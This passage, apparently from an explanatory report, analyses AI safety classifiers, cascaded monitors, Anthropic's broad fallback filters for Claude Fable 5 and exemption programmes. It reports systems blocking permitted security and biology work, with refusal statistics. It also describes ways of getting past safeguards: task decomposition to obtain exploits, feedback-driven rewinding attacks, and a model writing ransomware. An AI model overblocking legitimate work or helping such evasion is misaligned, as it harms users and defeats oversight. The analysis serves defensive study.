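Kramár and colleagues also found that a simple probe, which averaged its scores over the whole prompt, missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the score. If this probe were the first stage, almost none of the attacks in long prompts would reach a second stage. The probe they selected scores stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, which reduced misses in long prompts to 3.0%.

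### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning model

OpenAI gives its first stage an easier task, recognising the topic. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, reports separate results for the two tiers of its biology monitor. Content that the first tier recognises as biology goes to a reasoning model, which compares it with a list of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. The monitor checks the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer.

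In the table, recall is the share of relevant content that a tier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Tier | Content it should flag | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | Examples representing live traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons-related content and substantial dual-use help | Deliberately difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

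OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of its flags were on content unrelated to biology, and most of the correct ones were presumably on harmless schoolwork or medical questions. Those flags do users little harm, because the system blocks content only if the reasoning monitor also flags it.

Mistakes by the reasoning monitor matter more because they block the user. About 35% of its flags in the test were wrong. This figure doesn't estimate the error rate in live traffic, because OpenAI built the test from attacks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high and low risk. The share of wrong flags also depends on how many test cases were harmful. If half were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless cases.

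OpenAI acknowledges that it favoured recall at both tiers and that the system would sometimes block safe uses. The second tier also overblocks, and no third check corrects its mistakes. A cascade protects users from wrongful blocks only if the stage that makes the final decision is reasonably precise.

It can also miss harmful content at either tier. If the two recall figures applied to the same content and the tiers made independent errors, together they would catch about 80% of it (96.0% × 83.8%). The true figure for dangerous content could be higher, because such content may be easier to recognise as biology than the average biology question, and because the reasoning monitor's test was unusually hard.

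OpenAI has since applied the design to other risks. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity version, again with a topic classifier followed by a reasoning model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses several topic classifiers and escalates if any of them flags the content. It also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the layers are less likely to make the same mistakes.

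### Misses are hard to measure

An operator can count refusals in live traffic but can't easily count misses, because requests that the first stage clears never reach the second. Checking a random sample of the cleared requests would help only if harm were fairly common. In the earlier example of a million requests, layer A clears about 950,000, only one of which is harmful. A random check of 1% of the cleared requests would have a 1% chance of finding it. Checking requests that scored just below the threshold would probably find more, but it would miss attacks that the first stage scores as entirely safe.

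The developers therefore measure misses on test sets they built themselves. Anthropic uses attacks from its own testing programmes, Google's cybersecurity experts wrote or selected many of its attack prompts, and biology experts labelled OpenAI's difficult cases. The results depend heavily on which attacks a set contains. The probe Google selected missed 2.4% of the attacks in one set and 42.5% in another, although both sets started from the same kind of harmful request. Neither figure predicts how often attackers would succeed in practice, because real attackers can keep changing their approach.

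SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 17.1% were not all dangerous misses, because answers that are not refusals can vary widely in how much they help. Astra also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

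### Why a low average says little about specialists

Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous biology. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is a practical question from a working biologist. A million exchanges would then include 1,000 such questions and 500 refusals. If all the refusals fell on those questions, the biologists would be refused half the time, even though the average would still be 0.05%.

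Cunningham and colleagues did not report a separate rate for biologists, but they found a sign that wrongful flags are concentrated in science. When they set the probe and the separate classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. The probe provides more than half of the combined score in the final design, so the second stage may not fully remove this tendency. In Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged harmless security prompts 47 times as often as ordinary coding prompts.

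The second stages at all three companies assess the conversation, which often contains no proof that a specialist's work is authorised. OpenAI accepts in the GPT-5.4 card that its monitor will probably flag some valuable cybersecurity work, so it offers vetted access.

This affects how low the first threshold should be. Suppose the second check clears 99% of wrongful flags for most users but only half for virologists, and a cleared request still loses 2% of its value through delay. If the harm from an uncorrected wrongful block is 1, the average harm from a wrongful flag is about 0.03 for most users and 0.51 for virologists. When missing a harmful request is far worse than either, a threshold based on the figure for most users is about 17 times too low for virologists.

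## Blocking widely and falling back to a weaker model: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that sent almost every biology question, and much cybersecurity work, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose to block this widely, announced it, and said it would narrow the filters as soon as it could. Few operators have overblocked so openly. The company corrected the mistakes over the following five months.

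### Which requests Anthropic diverted

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

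Earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking much more. It had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Although they had not been trained for the task, they beat specialised protein models. Gene therapy researchers need this ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

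A filter can recognise a question about viral shells more easily than the purpose behind it. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably make finer distinctions, so it blocked nearly the whole subject, including questions from people trying to understand their symptoms or a laboratory result.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts requests by how likely they are to do harm. Some are clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find software vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. The classifiers are meant to block both groups, plus a safety margin of requests that have only a small chance of being harmful. Blocking this margin makes Anthropic more confident that it has caught the harmful requests, but it also means that Fable 5 answers only requests that look very clearly safe.

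In June, a schoolchild's question about cells and a virologist's question about a pathogen could both have been sent to Opus 4.8. The child's question fell within the safety margin, and Anthropic hoped to let such questions through once its classifier improved. Anthropic considered it correct to block the virologist's question because it was dual use.

The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past a classifier. Many jailbreaks (methods of evading a model's safeguards) unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier's boundary is far from the dangerous requests, a narrow jailbreak may unlock only harmless ones.

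In the first days after the launch, Amazon researchers got past the filter and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The researchers had therefore got into the filter's safety margin without reaching the abilities it was meant to restrict.

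Critics can use the same evidence, because if Haiku 4.5 could do the work, an attacker gained nothing by getting it from Fable 5, and blocking it prevented no harm directly. For the redeployment, Anthropic still added a stricter classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. The case for blocking such work therefore depends on the blocking's value as a buffer, which is hard to estimate because it depends on how many attackers would otherwise have gone on to something dangerous.

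### Launching early or waiting

Anthropic's main argument for the wide filter was that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months.

If the launch had been delayed eight weeks, everyone, including biologists, would have gone without Fable 5 for that time. With the wide filter, most people got Fable 5 at once, and biologists got Opus 4.8 for their biology questions, a model they could also have used during a delay. The launch therefore left hardly anyone worse off than waiting would have. This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on any premise about appeals or review.

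But Anthropic had options other than waiting, such as preparing vetted access for biologists in time for the launch instead of promising it for the following weeks. The argument also weakens with time, since avoiding a delay of a few weeks or months can justify an unusually wide filter only for about that long. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it again chose a wide margin in cybersecurity, because the new model was more capable. If every new model starts with a wide filter, people in the blocked fields may always be waiting for Anthropic to narrow it.

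### What fallback changes in the calculation

Anthropic argues that a reply from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal. The threshold rule can take this into account. Let *f* be the share of an answer's value that a harmless user loses when the weaker model replies. Let *g* be the share of the harm that a malicious user could still do with the weaker model's reply. A wrongful fallback then costs *fW*, and a correct one prevents (1 − *g*)*M*, so the operator should divert a request when

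*p* > *fW* / (*fW* + (1 − *g*)*M*).

As before, take *M* = 1,000 and *W* = 1. If harmless users lose a fifth of the value and the weaker model is useless to attackers, the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.02%. The illustrative appeal process lowered it only to 0.098%. If attackers also lose only a fifth of what they wanted, the threshold returns to 0.1%. Fallback supports wider blocking only when the weaker model is further behind on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones.

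Switching models can take little away from users on average but a lot from a would-be hacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5 and Opus 5 similar scores on a combined index of capabilities, 159.5 and 160.7. But in a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. This comparison doesn't measure the gap for either fallback, because Opus 5 later became the fallback for biology, while flagged cybersecurity requests continued to go to Opus 4.8.

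In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1's classifiers fired so consistently during capability tests that Anthropic considers the model's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, its fallback model. Falling back still gives an attacker more than a refusal does. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. But refusing those requests would have added little protection, because an attacker could have used Opus 4.8 directly.

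The value of *f* varies greatly between users. Someone who wants an explanation of a blood test may not notice the change of model. A scientist designing a protein may have chosen Fable 5 because Opus could not do the job, in which case *f* is close to 1 for her. Fallback is then little better than a refusal, and she may take longer to realize that she doesn't have a usable answer.

### What the published percentages count

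Anthropic has since reported large reductions in blocking, but the figures count different things.

| Release or update | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June | Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly |
| New biology classifier, 7 August | About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks in tests across Anthropic's products |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions or wrongful blocks, depending on the report |
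| Fable 5.2, 9 November | About 55% fewer | All blocks in early tests, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The launch figure counts each session once, however many requests it contains. If every session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.26% chance of triggering a filter, about 5% of sessions would include a fallback. A security engineer whose requests each had a 10% chance would see a fallback in 88% of her sessions.

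The complaints at launch came from such people. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, writes that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that Fable refused even to read a blog post linked to cybersecurity. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch to the weaker model, and suspected that the filter reacted to keywords. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, in an article carried by longform.social, reported the same problem with routine incident response. These accounts can't be used to estimate how often this happened, because people who had no trouble had little reason to speak up, but they are consistent with filters that Anthropic deliberately made broad.

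The August reduction mainly helped people outside the specialist fields. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions, and more help for clinicians. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The graduate student with the failing virus experiment probably noticed no change. If, for example, 90 of every 100 biology fallbacks had been everyday questions and 10 had been professional ones, removing 85 of the everyday ones would account for the whole reduction. Professional questions would then rise from a tenth of fallbacks to two-thirds.

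Journalists reported the September figure in two ways. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* described a 60% reduction in false positives. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all interventions affect harmless users, so the two numbers could be close. But Anthropic defines false positives as blocks of uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which excludes deliberate blocks of harmless dual-use work.

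Anthropic also changed what it intended to block. Fable 5.1 allows anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the filters still stop searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source. Some of the reduction in blocks may therefore come from a more permissive policy, not a more accurate classifier. Users benefit either way, but the reduction alone doesn't show that the classifier has got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

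*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) breaks down the November figure into a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and about 40% in biology blocks. If nearly all blocks belonged to these two categories, an overall fall of 55% means that cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's biology safeguards as "the same" in the model's system card. If that means the same as after the August update, then for every 100 biology fallbacks at launch there would have been 15 in August and about 9 in November. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured different models and probably different traffic.

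### What outside testers found

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A score obtained this way is a poor measure of Fable 5, since Opus 4.8 did at least part of the work.

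On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Fable 5's reported score drops from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals count as failures. That implies the model refused roughly two in five questions, whether the higher score includes the fallback model's answers or excludes the refused questions. The questions come from a published academic test, so nearly all of those refusals presumably blocked harmless requests. Many of the questions cover subjects that Anthropic chose to block, so the result is consistent with a fallback rate below 5% in everyday use.

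Neither result properly tests wrongful blocking. A proper test would need harmless requests that resemble people's real work, experts to confirm that they are harmless, and a record of which layer stopped each one. RefusalBench comes closer because it uses matched protein-design tasks, but Weidener and colleagues ran it in May, before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic's own results include a cleaner comparison. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so differences between their scores should come mostly from the safeguards. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards. paddo describes the tasks as unrelated to cybersecurity.

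The filters intervened more often than the gap suggests, because falling back lowers Fable's score only when Opus 4.8 then fails the task. If, hypothetically, Opus 4.8 could complete 70% of the diverted tasks that Mythos 5.1 would have solved, a loss of 5.1 points would mean that the filters had diverted about 17% of all tasks. A small loss in score can therefore hide many wrongful blocks. In this example, fallback still works as intended, because refusals would have lost all of those tasks.

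Users did not always recognise a fallback. According to paddo, many insisted after the July redeployment that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm took a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. People who blame the model for a poor answer are unlikely to complain about a filter, even if a notice told them about it.

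### Safeguards that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that weakened its help with advanced AI development without switching to another model. According to the original description, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote, or making small changes to its weights.

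Anthropic hid the safeguard because an invisible filter can be narrower. When a block is visible, an attacker can reword the request until something gets through, and each attempt shows more of where the boundary lies. The operator then has to put the boundary further from the dangerous requests, which blocks more harmless ones. When the safeguard is hidden, an attacker who receives a mediocre answer can't tell whether the filter acted or the model did badly.

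Anthropic uses this kind of probing in its own tests. In one test, an automated attacker can make 400 calls to the protected model. It gets feedback when the safeguards block it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The attack would be much harder without that feedback.

The hidden safeguard was narrow by Anthropic's estimates, affecting 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations used Fable 5 about as much as others did, at least 30% of their traffic would have been affected. They were probably heavier users, which would make the percentage lower but still far above the 0.03% average.

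A wrongful block also does more harm when it is hidden. A researcher who can see the fallback can use another service or ask for a correction, but one who can't see it may conclude that her idea has failed, or publish a test of a model without knowing that Anthropic had weakened it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, though critical, accepts that Anthropic was entitled to its visible but frustrating cybersecurity and biology filters, and that using them was consistent with the company's views. It regards the hidden safeguard as the damaging part of the release.

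Anthropic quickly gave way and made this safeguard visible to users. A changelog entry in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated 11 June, two days after the launch, records that an earlier version of the document had described the safeguard's initial form. Making it visible meant accepting more wrongful blocks in exchange for letting users know about them. Any operator who wants to rely on appeals has to make the same trade, which gives review more mistakes to correct.

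### Correction by retraining

The large reductions in wrongful blocks came from revising the classifier, not from reviewing individual complaints. For the August update, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules in the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

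Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the new safeguards partly as a response to customer feedback. Anthropic also keeps traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, which lets its staff look for wrongful blocks that nobody reported. Some customers didn't wait for the new safeguards. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

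The biology update came 59 days after the launch, though Fable 5 had been available for only about 40 of them because of the suspension. The update didn't help someone whose question had fallen back to the weaker model in June. In the threshold calculation, *d* was 1 for her, because she lost the full value of the correction. But people who asked similar questions after the update benefited without having to do anything.

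Over a longer period, retraining can reduce the harm from wrongful blocks more than appeals do. If wrongful biology blocks would otherwise continue at a constant rate for a year, and retraining removes 85% of them after eight and a half weeks, the year's total falls by about 71%. In the earlier illustration, appeals recovered 1.5% of the harm. An appeal process would have to be very widely used, fast and accurate to achieve a similar reduction.

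However, the prospect of retraining is no reason to lower the blocking threshold in the meantime. A wrongful block in June harms the user just as much if a better classifier arrives in August. An operator can also learn from requests without blocking them. It can run a classifier on live traffic without acting on its flags, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and have people or a stronger model examine the results. Retraining makes the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so the operator can stay just as cautious with fewer mistakes.

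Anthropic could make these corrections in weeks because most of the caution was in the classifiers. When the company tested its models without the classifiers on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% with no system prompt and 0.59% with the instructions used on Anthropic's chat website. If the model itself had learned to avoid biology, a new classifier would not have helped.

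An automatic second check could not have replaced this work either. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter already has one, modelled on Cunningham and colleagues' cascade. But a second stage that follows Anthropic's rules will confirm the blocks in the safety margin until someone changes those rules.

### Whether fewer blocks meant more misses

An operator can reduce wrongful blocks by raising the classifier's threshold and accepting more misses. An 85% fall in fallbacks is therefore an improvement only if the classifier still catches harmful requests. Anthropic's August announcement does not give a miss rate. Anthropic says the new classifier "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use content, but not how much it misses or whether it misses more than before.

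Anthropic reported further cybersecurity results in September, with Fable 5.1's classifiers reaching the top of the scale for recall on a collection of harmful examples. They blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers, but more than Opus 5's. An AI grader picked out the purely defensive sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 traffic. People may have used the stronger model for different work, so the block rates might not apply to it exactly.

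Reporting recall alongside wrongful blocks is the right way to support a claim of improvement, but a test in which the classifier catches every example can't show small changes in recall. If the test had 1,000 examples and the classifier caught them all, the true miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 0.3%. Attackers also aren't limited to a fixed list of examples. In Anthropic's test with the automated attacker that can rewind, Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

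Outside testers found few weaknesses. The security firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required a working exploit for a known vulnerability, and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

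The testers did find a way to use Fable 5.1, though. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw, testing the fix or explaining a class of vulnerability, without showing Fable 5.1 the overall aim. In four sessions, they got a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could produce comparable results on their own.

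A wider margin would be a poor defence against this method, because the filter would have to block fixes, tests and explanations, which are the daily work of the people Anthropic wants to help. Monitoring that connects a user's requests over time would be more likely to work, because the pattern across them may be suspicious even when each one is harmless. It would fail only if the attacker spread the requests over several accounts or companies.

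Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, despite 55% fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still directs organisations that need more help with cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. If the safeguards are equally robust, at least half of Fable 5.1's blocks were adding almost no protection by November. That supports Anthropic's view that a wide filter can be a temporary substitute for a precise one. It also supports the critics, because the classifier's imprecision caused those users to be blocked with almost no gain in safety.

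## Exemptions and appeals for users of AI services

Retraining a classifier takes weeks or months, but a security engineer whose work the classifier blocks may need help today. She can apply for an exemption in advance, report an individual block as a mistake, or appeal if the company closes her account.

| Remedy | Error it corrects | What the user provides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The filter lacks a fact about the person asking | Proof of identity and of the work | The approved user, on later requests |
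| Report of a wrongful block | The filter misread a request that the rules allow | A description of what happened | Mostly later users, once the classifier improves |
| Appeal against a ban | The company misjudged how somebody used an account | A case for restoring the account | The banned user |

It may be right to block a question about a dangerous virus when the sender is unknown, but wrong when the sender is a virologist. If the text is the same in both cases, retraining cannot fix this, but exempting the virologist can. A ban is a judgement about a person's conduct, perhaps over months, and it removes an account's harmless uses along with the suspicious ones.

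Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, the company may warn, limit, suspend or ban users it suspects of a violation, but running into a block is not by itself a violation. Users were not always told this. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security researcher describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in April about new configuration options in git, a tool that tracks changes to code. The researcher received an error message that the request appeared to violate the policy. Users who think they have broken a rule may be slower to complain about a mistaken block.

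### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. From April 2026 it ran two schemes for defenders. Project Glasswing opened Claude Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program loosened the filters on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October Anthropic merged them into one program with three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table is based on Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

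| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks), exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
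| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | 25 | None |

In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave a target of seven business days for every applicant, so the wait for the lowest tier is now much shorter.

Applicants describe their security work and prove who they are. Individuals need a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside verification company, stores the images, but Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to review an appeal. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number.

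The higher tiers have stricter requirements. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of client work from the past 12 months. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation.

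An account with looser filters is worth stealing, so members must also secure their accounts. Defense Access requires members to use a second login factor and to replace their API keys, which let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will require a phishing-resistant login method and no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

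Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Others may eventually use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 24 November. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how the system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

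Retention matters because an exemption replaces some prevention with detection. Anthropic no longer blocks a member's doubtful requests, but it can review a series of them later and withdraw access. This works better against someone who needs weeks of help than someone who needs a single answer.

Approval does not lift every block. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails) and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Work for clients requires a separate application. Anthropic warns members that the filters may still block work that their tier allows.

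Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Those who qualify only for a lower tier than they requested get that tier while the review continues. Reapplying can correct a refusal caused by a missing certificate or the wrong type of account. It is less useful against some of the other reasons Anthropic listed in October, which an honest firm may be unable to change, such as the legal environment an organisation operates in, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, or a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies.

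### Biologists and OpenAI's users

The cyber program does not lift the biology filters. Biologists apply instead to the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted researchers. Before that program opened, Anthropic told applicants for its rare disease research grants, which had a deadline of 2 August 2026, that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

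Like their predecessors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. In one of Anthropic's own comparisons, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific tasks. The exemption therefore added only 0.7 points across a broad range of science, but it could determine whether a virologist whose questions nearly all trigger the filter can use the model.

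The graduate student with the failing virus experiment is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic describes the recipients of Mythos 5.2 as vetted organisations as well as life scientists. She would probably need her laboratory or university to apply. If that takes a month, she will have redesigned the experiment or given up on it by then.

OpenAI has a similar scheme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses security work less often, to vetted participants. The model can search compiled software for flaws without the source code, a task that Anthropic's filters stopped for ordinary users of Fable 5.1.

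Anthropic gives members the same model with looser filters, while OpenAI released a model that refuses fewer requests. An operator that has trained much of its caution into a model has to either release a different model, as OpenAI did, or give the model different instructions for exempted users.

### What vetting adds to a classifier

Vetting supplies evidence about the sender, and a little of it can change the right decision.

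Suppose that 1% of requests for help with testing an exploit come from attackers, and that half of the honest senders but only 1% of the attackers could pass the vetting. Among people who passed, the chance that a request is harmful falls from 1% to about 0.02%. If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking an honest one, the operator should block requests that have more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The operator should therefore block this request from an unvetted user and answer it for a vetted one.

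If 10% of attackers could pass vetting, the chance of harm among members would be about 0.2%, and the operator should block members too. In this example, the exemption is justified only while fewer than about 5% of attackers pass. Exemptions for dangerous work therefore depend on good vetting, just as escalation depends on an accurate second check.

Little public evidence exists on how good the vetting is. The researcher who asked about git was approved within a few days of registering and thought the checks were not very robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware on request, although the approval was not supposed to cover that. This was one person's experience in April, under the old program. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to a new member, still listed ransomware, mass data theft and systems for controlling hacked machines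 among the activities the company would block.

Professional standing doesn't show what a person intends to do. In CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic describes blocking scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. An exemption programme that checked only whether applicants were real scientists might have approved them. This is a reason to keep monitoring people after approving them and to limit each exemption to the work they described in their applications.

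The researcher compares the program to the identity checks that banks carry out under US law. A bank confirms who a customer is, learns what normal activity looks like for that customer, and watches risky customers more closely. The comparison explains why a weak identity check may still be useful. The check ties later misuse to a name, which may deter some attackers who could have passed it.

The work that exempted users do counts in favor of exemptions. According to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws so far have a critical or high severity rating. The figures don't show how many the partners would have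 found with other tools, but filters that block most cybersecurity work would have obstructed much of this effort. Under the threshold rule, wrongly blocking these users can therefore count as very harmful, because it affects everyone who runs the software.

### People whom exemptions do not reach

Exemptions favour people who can document what they do. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access makes AI companies a new centre of power, because they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm used to compete through its staff, data and infrastructure, and now it also needs a model company's approval.

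Anthropic has partly addressed this by opening Defense Access to independent researchers, volunteer maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters. But individuals can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, and a new firm may have to wait until it has been registered for a year. People on the free plan can't apply at all.

Vetting can also make things worse for users without exemptions. In the example where 1% of senders are attackers, half of the honest senders get exemptions and leave the general pool, while nearly all the attackers stay. The chance that a request from the pool is harmful then rises from 1% to about 2%. An operator that follows the threshold rule would have reason to block the remaining users a little more, although nothing about them has changed.

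Applying for an exemption also takes effort, so it is worthwhile only for users who are often wrongly blocked. If an application takes two hours and each wrongful block wastes 20 minutes, the exemption has to prevent six blocks to save as much time as the application took. A penetration tester may reach that number in a morning, while a web developer may never reach it.

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes being in roughly the second position. He asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to waiting for an exemption, to handing over his passport, and to data retention that might expose his company's intellectual property. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, which demonstrated the flaw,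 helped fix it and confirmed the fix.

*Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German commentary on the post, notes that the post describes a single experience and that the engineer does not name the Claude model involved. It also notes that Anthropic's policy does not prohibit security research on systems the user owns or operates. The filters therefore stopped something the rules allow. It is less clear whether Anthropic would call this a mistake. The company tells users they need no exemption to review code or patch known issues, but it puts confirming vulnerabilities in Defense Access, and the engineer's task included proving that the flaw was real.

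He also argues that criminals do not apply for exemptions, because they can use open-weight models modified not to refuse. This is persuasive for his own request, since another model did the same work and the block prevented no harm but wasted his time. It is less persuasive for exploits that only the most capable models can build, because an attacker has no easy substitute for those models.

Even a fast exemption programme doesn't help a person with one urgent question. A company that discovers an intruder in its network tonight needs help with incident response, which Defense Access covers, but the target for a decision is two days. Even if Anthropic met that target, the exemption would arrive too late unless the company had applied before it had any reason to.

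### Reporting a single block

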